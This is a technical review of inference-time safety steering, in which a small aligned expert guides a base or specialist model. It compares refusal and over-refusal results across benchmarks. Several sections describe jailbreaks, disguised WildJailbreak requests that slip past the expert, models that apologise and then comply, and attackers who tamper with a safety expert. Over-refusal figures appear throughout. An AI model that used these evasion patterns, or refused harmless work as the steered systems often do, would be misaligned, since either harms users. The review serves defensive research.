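Several of the systems tested on these benchmarks steer only the opening of a reply. An experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, shows why. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, which began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then tested the base model, which has had no alignment training. Its replies were harmful 68.6% of the time without a forced opening, 14.4% when forced to begin with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model has learned from pre-training text alone that detailed instructions rarely follow such an apology.

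Qi, Panda and colleagues also found that the per-token KL divergence between aligned and base models on harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model continues it much as its base model would. They attribute this to the training data, because people who write example dialogues almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it.

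Newer training can suppress unsafe text further into the reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised average suppression at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 under standard preference training to 9.0. But a system that uses its safety expert for only six tokens would benefit little from an expert trained this way.

### SafeDecoding and SafeInfer

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *SafeDecoding* to protect chat models against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training. To make the expert, they gave the chat model 36 harmful requests and collected its refusals. They used GPT-4 to discard any reply that did not clearly refuse, which left at most 72 examples. Fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on these took less than a minute. Because the examples use the model's own wording, the expert's most probable tokens stay close to those of the original.

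While sampling, the program lists each model's most probable tokens and lengthens both lists until they have five tokens in common. It scores these five by

$$P(v) + \alpha\,\big(P^+(v) - P(v)\big)$$

The formula is a sum mixture when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, so each token's score is three times the expert's probability minus twice the original model's. In the three-token example used throughout, "Sorry" scores 0.10 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.35 and "Sure" scores −1.25, so greedy decoding picks "Sorry". The formula applies only to the first two tokens of the response, and the original model writes the rest.

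Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weak safety training. SafeDecoding reduced this to between 0% and 4%. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, fell only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. The expert model alone scored only 3.46, because it also refused harmless requests.

These results are only loosely relevant to replacing alignment training, because the expert is as large as the model it protects, and that model had usually received some alignment training already. The test closest to using an unaligned model was on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 that its developer deliberately left uncensored. The success rate of plain AdvBench requests on Dolphin fell only from 90% to 66%. In 31 of 250 replies, a model with SafeDecoding refused at first and then complied.

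*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) used an unsafe anti-expert, a model fine-tuned on about 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. At every token, the method took the larger of the two models' probabilities, rescaled the result, and subtracted nearly all of it from the main model's distribution. It also shifted the main model's internal activations towards examples of safe answers. Harmful replies to AdvBench fell from 20.0% to 2.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 65.0% to 21.5% for a Mistral chat model. For Llama 2, subtraction alone lowered the rate to 1.9%, so the anti-expert accounted for most of the reduction.

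SafeDecoding's main drawback, which did not show up on MT-Bench, is that it can make a model refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, Banerjee and colleagues found that SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate from 17.8% to 80.3%, while SafeInfer raised it only to 20.1%.

### Three tokens to start, six tokens to steer

ALIGNBEAM, from June 2026, comes closer to the proposal. Its expert, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has three billion parameters, and the models it steers have seven to eight billion in the main tests and 70 billion in another. Some of them have had no alignment training. Chawla and colleagues designed it mainly for specialist models, such as medical ones, whose further training has worn away their safety. Sampling has four steps:

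1. **Start.** The expert reads the request with a two-line safety prompt, and the main model reads it without one. The program translates the expert's top tokens into the main model's vocabulary and averages the two models' probabilities for each. The three tokens with the highest averages start three separate replies.
2. **Steer.** Each reply grows to six tokens, and at each step the program adds the token with the highest average.
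3. **Finish.** The main model completes all three replies alone. If a reply has opened with a stock refusal, the program cuts it off about 20 tokens later, because a base model left to continue after a refusal tends to make things up.
4. **Choose.** A separate copy of the expert rates the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and the program returns the reply with the lowest rating.

In the three-token example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" would each start one reply, and the judge would have to identify the harmful one.

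ALIGNBEAM averages the two models' probabilities instead of multiplying them, so the expert cannot block a token just by giving it a probability near zero. The result depends on which model is more certain. Suppose the expert gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95, and the main model gives it almost none. With equal weights, another token can win only if the main model gives it more than about 0.90. With an expert weight of 0.25, that threshold falls to about 0.30. The measured refusal rates fit this arithmetic. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 41.2% at an expert weight of 0.10, 81.0% at 0.25, 94.4% at 0.50 and 93.5% at 0.75.

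Chawla and colleagues paired the same expert with five main models. In the table, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains one of 22 stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "sorry".

| Main model | AdvBench, alone | AdvBench, ALIGNBEAM | HarmBench, alone | HarmBench, ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 17.5% | 94.4% | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| MedLlama 3 8B (medicine) | 40.2% | 91.7% | 16.8% | 78.4% |
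| Finance-Llama3 8B (finance) | 29.6% | 94.8% | 23.4% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B (mathematics) | 11.2% | 80.6% | 12.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 91.9% | 95.8% | 61.7% | 80.8% |
| Average | 38.1% | 91.5% | 25.9% | 76.4% |

The gains are large wherever the main model refused little to begin with. They also hold for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, where refusals rose from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench and from 9.6% to 71.9% on HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, a set of longer disguised requests, the average gain was only 1.5 percentage points.

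Qwen3 8B shares the expert's vocabulary, which allowed a comparison with proxy-tuning's log-ratio form. On 62 HarmBench requests that come with background text, automatic judges rated 64.5% of the base model's replies harmless. Proxy-tuning raised this by 4.9 points and ALIGNBEAM by 25.8. ALIGNBEAM beat proxy-tuning on five of six harmful test sets and was one point behind on the sixth. The choice of model family may partly explain ALIGNBEAM's lead, because the log-ratio adds less refusal when the small base model already refuses often, as Qwen3 8B does.

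### Where the refusals come from

Chawla and colleagues varied one part of the system at a time, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. When they varied the number of mixed tokens, they raised the expert's weight to 0.85.

| Mixed tokens | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals (harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| 0 (only the choice of starting tokens) | 30.4% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
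| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 32.4% |

Mixing three tokens gave about 95% of the gain from mixing 20, across both harmful sets combined. This agrees with the finding that a base model forced to begin with a refusal usually continues it.

DeepSeek-Math, the mathematics model, was an exception. When the expert steered its first six tokens, it produced a refusal and then the harmful answer. Its training on maths problems had rewarded answering every question, so it had not learned what follows a refusal. Mixing 20 tokens made this much rarer but did not eliminate it, which is why the results for this model use 20. Mixing only the first few tokens is therefore enough only if the main model tends to continue a refusal. Mixing more tokens also has a drawback, since Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests was nearly ten points higher with 20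 mixed tokens than with six.

To test how much the expert's own alignment training contributes, Chawla and colleagues replaced the expert with its base version, which is the same size but has had no alignment training.

| Benchmark | Main model alone | Unaligned expert | Aligned expert | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 57% |
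| HarmBench with background text | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% | 43% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% | 48% |

About half of the gain remains without an aligned expert, perhaps because the "unaligned" expert also refuses. This explanation is likelier than that of Chawla and colleagues, who credit writing several replies and choosing among them. With three replies and a judge but no token mixing after the start, AdvBench refusals reached only 30.4%. Removing the judge raised refusals from 94.4% to 97.9%. Qwen3 8B, a base model from the same developer, refused 91.9% of AdvBench prompts on its own, perhaps because its pre-training text includes many chatbot conversations. If the unaligned expert does refuse, the experiment compares a strong safety expert with a weaker one, and an expert from another family that had never learned to refuse could leave much less of the gain.

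The judge mainly reduces over-refusal. Without it, refusals on XSTest rose from 40.0% to 46.4%. This improvement is modest given that it requires writing three complete replies to every request.

### Harmless requests

With ALIGNBEAM, Llama 3.1 8B refused 40.0% of XSTest, up from 5.6%. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to cover all 450 prompts, which would mean 180 refusals, fewer than the 200 unsafe requests in the set. Some of those refusals must be correct, but the published figures do not show how many. The same settings gave 24.4% in the experiment on mixing weights. The reason for this difference is unclear, since changing the random seed gave values between 40.0% and 45.6%.

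The effect on harmless requests is clearer on two sets that contain nothing else. ALIGNBEAM raised the smaller model's refusals from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests resemble harmful ones, and from 10% to 26% on the 100 harmless requests of JailbreakBench. The 70-billion-parameter model's refusals rose from 8.2% to 30.2% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 6% to 27% on JailbreakBench.

Over-refusal gets worse with a smaller expert. Chawla and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with aligned experts of 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The steered model refused 99.2% of AdvBench prompts with the larger expert and 97.7% with the smaller one. On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused 41.1% with the larger expert and 62.8% with the smaller one. With the smaller expert, it also refused 78.9% of XSTest, or about 355 prompts. Even if these include all 200 unsafe prompts, it refused at least 155 of the 250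 harmless ones. A model seems to need very little capacity to recognise a request that sounds dangerous, but more to tell whether it really is. The proposal uses a small expert to save computing power, and increased over-refusal is one of the drawbacks.

Tests of general ability do not reveal these refusals of harmless requests. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, but nothing in a maths problem would prompt the expert to refuse. The run also used a more permissive prompt for the expert, one reply instead of three, and no judge, so it does not show how the settings that produced the safety results affect accuracy. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same problem with other defences, two of which refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

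Several groups have tried to use the expert more selectively. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found that using a small expert in SafeDecoding's formula either damaged maths performance or failed to make the model safe, depending on the expert's weight. Their method tracks how often the expert and the combined system agree. While agreement is high, it normally restricts the choice to tokens that both models favour. When agreement drops, it admits tokens that either model favours and gives the expert more weight. This raised Llama 2 7B Chat's over-refusal rate on XSTest only from 20.0% to 20.8%, as judged by a language model.

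That result did not hold for every model. When Qi, Lyu and colleagues reran the method, over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts hardly changed for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 but rose from 5.2% to 49.6% for Llama 3 8B. They also tested a system that uses only one model, running it with and without the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" and treating the difference in logits as a refusal signal. The table gives averages over three chat models and three test sets of each kind.

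| Use of the refusal signal | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always added | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtracted | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Added or subtracted case by case | 19.2% | 99.6% |

The case-by-case rule adds the signal only if the model would start its reply the same way without the instruction to refuse, and is confident enough about it. Otherwise it subtracts the signal. This works because a chat model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. A base model may not, and the rule would then subtract the signal on harmful requests. In the present proposal, the expert would have to make the decision instead, but small experts are weakest at making this distinction.

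### A fixed opening phrase and a filter

Chawla and colleagues compared ALIGNBEAM with much simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One starts every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the base model continue. Two others use LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, to screen either the request or the reply.

| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless) |
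|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 10% |
| Safety prompt | 15.6% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10% |
| Fixed opening phrase | 97.7% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.7% | 29% |
| ALIGNBEAM | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% | 26% |
| LlamaGuard on requests | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard on replies | 99.4% | 98.2% | 83.4% | 34.6% | 39% |

The fixed phrase did slightly better than ALIGNBEAM on all three harmful sets, and its over-refusal was higher, but by too little to be meaningful. It took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the base model alone, compared with 4.6 to 6.6 times for ALIGNBEAM's default. The phrase is the same whatever the user asks, so the refusals must come from how the base model continues it. A high AdvBench score is therefore poor evidence that the expert's judgment has transferred to the main model.

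The fixed phrase is unsuitable for deployment because even answers to harmless questions would begin by declining. Since "I cannot" is one of the 22 stock phrases counted as refusals, every reply would count as a refusal unless the count left out the opening, as it presumably did. An expert can in principle avoid this problem by steering towards a refusal only when the request calls for it. This is the main reason to prefer an expert to a fixed phrase, but over-refusal counts that ignore the phrase cannot measure this ability.

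Screening requests with LlamaGuard blocked more harmful and harmless requests than ALIGNBEAM did. It caught another 18.6% of HarmBench and 24.1% of Sorry-Bench, but wrongly blocked another 12% of each harmless set. Chawla and colleagues consider ALIGNBEAM's balance substantially better, but which balance is better depends on the use. ALIGNBEAM may suit a service that mostly answers harmless questions, while LlamaGuard would probably suit one where a single harmful answer could do great damage. A developer could also use both, but the table does not include that combination.

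### Matching phrases and judging harm

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that searching for stock phrases and judging harm measure different things. Phrase matching checks a response for the wording of a refusal, while a harm judge, usually a language model trained for the task, checks it for harmful content. The two methods can disagree because a response can contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful, or contain none and be harmless.

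| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase matching | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with that." | Refusal | Harmless |
| "I can't help with that." | No refusal | Harmless |
| Incoherent or repetitive text | No refusal | Harmless |
| An apology, then the instructions | Refusal | Harmful |
| Instructions, with a remark that this is illegal | Refusal | Harmful |

Phrase matching can miss many refusals. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the expert, phrase matching found refusals in 7.1% of the AdvBench replies, while the judge rated 99.6% harmless. Llama's polite refusals do not use the listed phrases. Phrase matching also put this expert's over-refusal on XSTest at only 7.1%, but that figure is not evidence that it refuses few harmless requests.

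The fourth row may explain conflicting results for SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues found that it raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 26.8% to 65.6% when refusals were counted by phrase matching, but only from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the replies. SafeDecoding controls only the first two tokens, so the chat model may often have begun with an apology and then answered the harmless question.

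In two papers, phrase matching agreed with human labels less often than model-based detectors did. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals and classified 77.5% of the replies correctly, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies to XSTest and the classifier WildGuard on 96.3%. Phrase matching works particularly badly on base models because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* notes, they do not reliably use the stock phrases even when they decline.

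ALIGNBEAM's headline result is a gain in matched phrases, which Chawla and colleagues call a lower bound on the true gain in safety. However, the gain is smaller when measured by their own judges. Harmless replies rose from 66.5% to 97.2% on AdvBench, a gain of 30.7 points compared with 53.4 by phrase matching, and from 54.2% to 89.2% on HarmBench, a gain of 35.0 points compared with 50.5. The main models look safer to the judges at the start because many of their replies are incoherent, which is not a safeguard to rely on. The judges' figures are more useful for measuring how many harmful replies remain. With ALIGNBEAM, about 3% of replies to AdvBench and 11% of replies to HarmBench were still harmful, although the requests were short and made no attempt to get around the expert.

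## Comparisons across model pairs: guidance on text the expert did not write

A model that writes alone always continues its own text, but the expert in a combined system must predict the next token of a text that another model has partly written, sometimes on a subject the expert knows little about. This is distribution shift, where a model works on text unlike its training data. Each poor suggestion becomes part of the text and makes it even less familiar to both models.

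Research on distillation has measured this effect. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In one common version, the teacher scores text that the student has written. *O²PD* (2026) tested a Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion parameters and a student with 1.7 billion on competition maths. Alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student solved 73.8%. The teacher was less accurate when it had to finish solutions that the student had begun, and its accuracy fell further as the student's part got longer. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) found a similar decline in multilingual reasoning.

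Unfamiliar text is only part of the explanation. The student's accuracy rose when it continued the teacher's solutions, which it had not written either, so much depends on the quality of the beginning. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline where the student's solution was wrong. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) improved the teacher's results by adapting it to beginnings the student had written. Developers could adapt a safety expert to the base model's text in the same way.

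On harmful requests, the expert is in the teacher's position, because it is the safer model and has to continue the less safe model's text.

### How errors grow with length

If every token has the same independent chance $e$ of being wrong, a text of $n$ tokens contains no error with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of a flawless text is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and objects that errors are not independent, since a model can use its earlier text as input and sometimes recover. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes instead that later tokens never undo an error.

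For a combined system, we can limit the calculation to the tokens the expert influences. Suppose a reply has 300 tokens and the expert's suggestions are wrong 2% of the time. For the last column of the table, we add feedback by assuming that the error rate rises to 10% once the text contains a mistake.

| Share of tokens guided | Chance of at least one error | Average errors, no feedback | Average errors, with feedback |
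|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 84% | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Without feedback, three times as many guided tokens bring three times as many errors. With feedback, they bring almost five times as many.

Whether real models behave like this depends on how they were trained. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), ordinary next-token training can avoid this growth if the model can represent the true distribution of the text exactly. That guarantee does not cover two models trained separately.

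### A survey of model pairs

Gan and colleagues used Nudging to test how much the choice of models matters. Nudging has the expert model choose the next word whenever the base model is uncertain. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, and the experts were aligned models with one to two billion parameters from the same three families. The survey covered nine models, including the base models' own aligned versions, and six benchmarks of maths, knowledge, science, truthfulness and safety.

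How well a base model did depended on the expert it was paired with. Llama 3.1 8B alone solved 11% of a sample of GSM8K maths problems. A Gemma expert raised this to 59%, but a Qwen expert only to 27%. Pairing models from the same family did not always help, since the Qwen expert made the Qwen base model worse on all six benchmarks. Llama and Gemma experts did about as well with base models from other families as with those from their own.

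Gan and colleagues first suspected a mismatch of vocabularies. They measured how often the expert's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. With only nine pairs, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant, so this is weak evidence of no effect.

The share of guided tokens was more informative. Pairs with more guidance did worse, significantly so on three of the six benchmarks, and results were generally poor once the expert supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues explain this as a cascade. In their example, the expert writes a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, the calculation stops making sense, and the base model becomes uncertain, which triggers more guidance from the expert.

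The finding is a correlation, but one comparison supports the explanation. On the full GSM8K test, Gemma 2 9B scored 59% when it received guidance from the Llama expert on 10.0% of tokens, and 50% when it received guidance from the Qwen expert on 23.5%. The base model, the questions and the threshold were the same, so the extra uncertainty must have come from what the Qwen expert wrote. Mistakes in that text could have caused it, but so could an unfamiliar layout.

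Gan and colleagues tried rejecting all further suggestions once the share of guided tokens passed 15%. Accuracy fell by 2 to 9 percentage points in all four pairs they tested, because the limit also discarded good suggestions. This suggests that guidance itself did not do the damage. A high share of guided tokens is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a cutoff, and a developer can check it on a small sample before choosing a pair.

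### Weighting each model by its confidence

BlendIn, the remedy that Gan and colleagues propose, keeps Nudging's threshold but averages the two models' probabilities instead of handing over the word. Let $\hat p$ and $\hat p^{+}$ be the top probabilities of the base model and the expert, and let $v^{+}$ be the expert's most probable token. The expert's mixing weight is

$$w = \frac{\hat p^{+}}{\hat p + \hat p^{+}} + 0.1\,P(v^{+})$$

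with a maximum of 1. The first term favours the more confident model. The second is a small bonus when the base model also finds the expert's token plausible. The program then picks the token with the highest average.

Suppose the base model gives a minus sign a probability of 0.35 and a plus sign 0.15, while the expert gives them 0.40 and 0.45. Nudging would output the expert's plus sign. BlendIn sets $w$ to 0.58, and the minus sign scores higher, 0.38 to 0.32. If the expert instead gives the plus sign 0.70 and the minus sign 0.15, the plus sign scores higher, 0.52 to 0.21.

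When BlendIn intervenes, it always chooses the expert's favourite token, as Nudging would, if the expert gives that token a probability $\hat p^{+}$ above about 0.63. That token scores at least $w\hat p^{+}$, where $w$ is the expert's weight, and any other token scores at most $w(1-\hat p^{+}) + (1-w)\hat p$. BlendIn intervenes only if $\hat p$, the base model's top probability, is below 0.4, and the first score is always larger when $\hat p^{+}$ is also above about 0.63. BlendIn can therefore correct the expert's mistakes only when the expert is unsure. The expert's confidence is a sound guide only if the expert is well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives 70% are right about 70% of the time, and there is little reason to expect this on text unlike its training data.

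The table gives accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Expert | Base model | Base alone | Nudging | Nudging, 15% limit | BlendIn | Aligned version of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 27% | 25% | 31% | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 54% | 46% | 56% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 67% | 58% | 67% | 86% |

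BlendIn's gains over Nudging are at most four problems in 100, and every combination scores far below the aligned version of its base model. The advertised improvement of "up to 50%" is relative, from 10% to 15% on a sample of XSTest. On the full test sets, with three pairs and three benchmarks, six of the nine scores did not change and the other three rose by one or two points, well within the margins of error. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that such methods cannot yet fully replace alignment training.

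Two inconsistencies make even these small gains doubtful. For the Qwen expert and the Llama base model, BlendIn's default settings score 29% on the full GSM8K test in one table and 12% in another. In the second table, a fixed weight of 0.5 scored 28%, so the confidence formula did worse than ignoring confidence. On XSTest, Nudging scored 2–10% on the sample and 47–90% on the full test for the same three pairs, a gap too large to be chance. The margins of error on the full test are also consistent with 250 prompts, which is the number of harmless requests in XSTest. If those are the prompts, the scores don't measure whether the models refuse harmful requests.

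### Subjects the expert does not know

The problem is worse when the base model is a specialist, because a general-purpose expert lacks the specialist's training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) applied BlendIn to the maths model Mathstral 7B, which scored 79.0% on GSM8K without an expert. Pairing it with each of three experts lowered the score to about 76%, and pairing it with a fourth, Qwen3 8B, lowered it to 27.7%.

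Mathstral could still do the maths, since the correct answer appeared somewhere in 84.8% of the wrong replies. Mathstral would have ended the reply after reaching it, but the expert kept the text going, and the scoring program took a later number as the answer. A Llama expert overrode the end of the reply just as often, in 99% of cases, yet accuracy stayed at 76.1%. The same fault could affect safety, because a base model that keeps writing after a refusal may go on to comply, as some systems in the safety benchmarks did.

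### Other rules for when to intervene

Fei and colleagues reported more favourable results in the original Nudging experiments. Across 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Llama 2 70B with a small expert averaged 57.9%, compared with 56.7% for its own chat version. Gemma 2 27B with a small expert averaged 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its chat version. Results changed little for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, and larger experts from the same family added almost nothing. But the expert's family mattered here too. Gemma 2 27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K with a Llama 2 expert and 43.3% with an OLMo expert of the same size.

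Fei and colleagues tested safety on only one part of a general instruction benchmark, where GPT-4o rated the combined models about as safe as the aligned ones. They note that the rule assumes a well-calibrated base model.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, replace the expert with a value model, which estimates how good the finished reply will be if it continues with a given token $v$. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, steers only where the base model's entropy is above a threshold. There it multiplies each token's base probability by $e^{\beta V(v)}$, where $V(v)$ is the value model's estimate and $\beta$ sets the strength. Choosing positions by entropy worked better overall than choosing them at random, by their place in the reply, or by the model's attention patterns. The best results usually came from steering 20%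 to 80% of tokens, with the threshold near 1.0 for most models and tasks.

Safety was one of the three main tests. The base models were more uncertain on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, so the same threshold led to more steering. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 10, on 100 requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions.

| Base model | Alone | Every token steered | Sparse steering | Aligned version |
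|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |

Sparse steering did about as well as steering every token. It beat the aligned version of Qwen but fell far short of the aligned version of Llama. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the Llama base model's repetitive, poorly organised text. GPT-4o also rated helpfulness and detail, so the scores don't measure safety alone. The method has two drawbacks as a substitute for alignment training. The value model needed training on about 117,000 replies and was as large as the base model in the main tests. The value model also scores only the base model's ten most probable tokens, so it cannot start a refusal if the refusal's first token is not among them.

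TUSA, from *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), uses the expert's uncertainty instead of the base model's. The expert is a classifier with four million parameters that reads the base model's internal state and accepts or rejects the proposed token. At most tokens its entropy was close to $\ln 2$, the value for a coin flip, so systems that consult it at every token act mostly on guesses. This result comes from one tiny classifier, and a safety expert with billions of parameters may not be as uncertain.

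TUSA measures the classifier's confidence as $\ln 2$ minus its entropy. A 55% probability of rejection gives a confidence of 0.005, and a 90% probability gives 0.37. The program multiplies this by a score for how rare the proposed word is in ordinary text, and uses the classifier only if the product is high compared with the last ten tokens. Common words such as "the" rarely qualify. The classifier can still intervene when it is barely better than guessing if its confidence was even lower on the preceding tokens.

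The rule skipped about half the interventions. Zhu and colleagues report that it improved "safety preference" by up to 15.6% over consulting the classifier at every token, but that measure combines helpfulness and harmlessness. In the test with the 15.6% gain, helpfulness rose 36.2 points and harmlessness fell 5.5. Across three safety benchmarks, harmlessness fell in eight of nine tests with Mistral models and rose in five of six with Llama models. All of these models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiments do not show how TUSA would work with a base model.

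| Method | When it intervenes | Share of tokens | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Base model's top probability is low | About 10% | One part of a general benchmark |
| BlendIn | Same, then weights by confidence | 10–35% | XSTest |
| Sparse Inference-time Alignment | Base model's entropy is high | 20–80% | HEx-PHI |
| TUSA | Classifier is confident and the word is rare | 27–67% | SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, HarmfulQA |

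### Harmful text that the base model writes confidently

The first three methods in the table do not intervene when the base model is certain, even if the continuation is harmful, as in the earlier three-token example. Hu and colleagues concede that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan and colleagues give the example of a coding model that writes detailed malware with high certainty.

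Their safety results for specialist models fit this concern. Nudging and BlendIn both used experts from the base model's own family, which was meant to give the two methods the best conditions.

| Model and measure | Alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, insecure programs | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Maths model, appropriate replies to XSTest | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Medical model, unsafe requests refused | 99% | 100% | 99% |

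The maths and medical models left little room for improvement. The coding model left more, but neither method made much difference to it. Gan and colleagues' method, CREST, reduced insecure programs to 14%. It checks the first few tokens of the reply for signs of harm, however confident the base model is, and then shifts the base model's internal activations in a direction taken from an aligned model. This produced only about 14 fewer insecure programs out of 351, so the improvement could be partly chance, and CREST does not combine token probabilities. A system that does could use the expert at every token to catch harmful text that the base model generates confidently, but it would then rely on the expert throughout a text that the expert mostly did not write.

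## Adversarial evidence: what an attacker can change in a combined system

Most of the harmful requests tested so far were short and direct, and were not designed to exploit the way a system combines its models. A determined attacker would look for weaknesses in that combination, and which ones they could exploit depends on what they control.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
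| Prompt | The text of the request | A customer of a hosted chatbot |
| Member | One of the combined models | Someone who tampered with a safety expert before a company adopted it |
| Sampler | The weights and the program that combines the models | Anyone who downloads an open model |

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can only write prompts from attackers with full access to the model. Consensus sampling, the abstaining method from the section on risk guarantees, addresses corrupted members of a combined system.

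### Prompts that mislead both models

ALIGNBEAM raised refusal rates by an average of more than 50 points on AdvBench and HarmBench, but by only 1.5 points on WildJailbreak, which hides the purpose of each request in several sentences of framing. Refusals on WildJailbreak averaged 21.0%, compared with 19.5% for the main models alone. The table compares the count of stock phrases with the verdicts of a harm judge.

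| Main model | Refusals, alone | Refusals, ALIGNBEAM | Harmless replies, alone | Harmless replies, ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 13.3% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 30.1% |
| MedLlama 3 8B | 14.1% | 16.2% | 22.5% | 27.1% |
| Finance-Llama3 8B | 42.7% | 33.2% | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.5% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 16.1% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Average | 19.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 31.4% |

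Chawla and colleagues attribute the finance model's decline to wording, because its cautionary remarks contain the listed phrases and the expert's polite refusals do not. But the judge's figure also fell slightly, so wording can't fully explain the decline. Even by the judge's count, more than two-thirds of the replies were still harmful with ALIGNBEAM.

Some disguises fail. For example, professional vocabulary alone does not seem to get a harmful request past the expert. On 900 harmful medical requests written in clinical or academic language, ALIGNBEAM raised the share of MedLlama's replies that were harmless from 77.3% to 96.8%.

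Chawla and colleagues say WildJailbreak works so much better because the expert influences only the first six tokens. I doubt that this is the main cause. DeepSeek-Math had 20 steered tokens and gained only 3.5 points in refusals. Proxy-tuning normally steers every token, but it did no better than ALIGNBEAM in a comparison with Qwen2.5 7B as the main model and an expert of the same size. Harmless replies rose from 20.1% to 31.5% with proxy-tuning and to 35.1% with ALIGNBEAM. It seems more likely that the disguise also misleads the expert. Testing the expert alone on the same requests would settle this.

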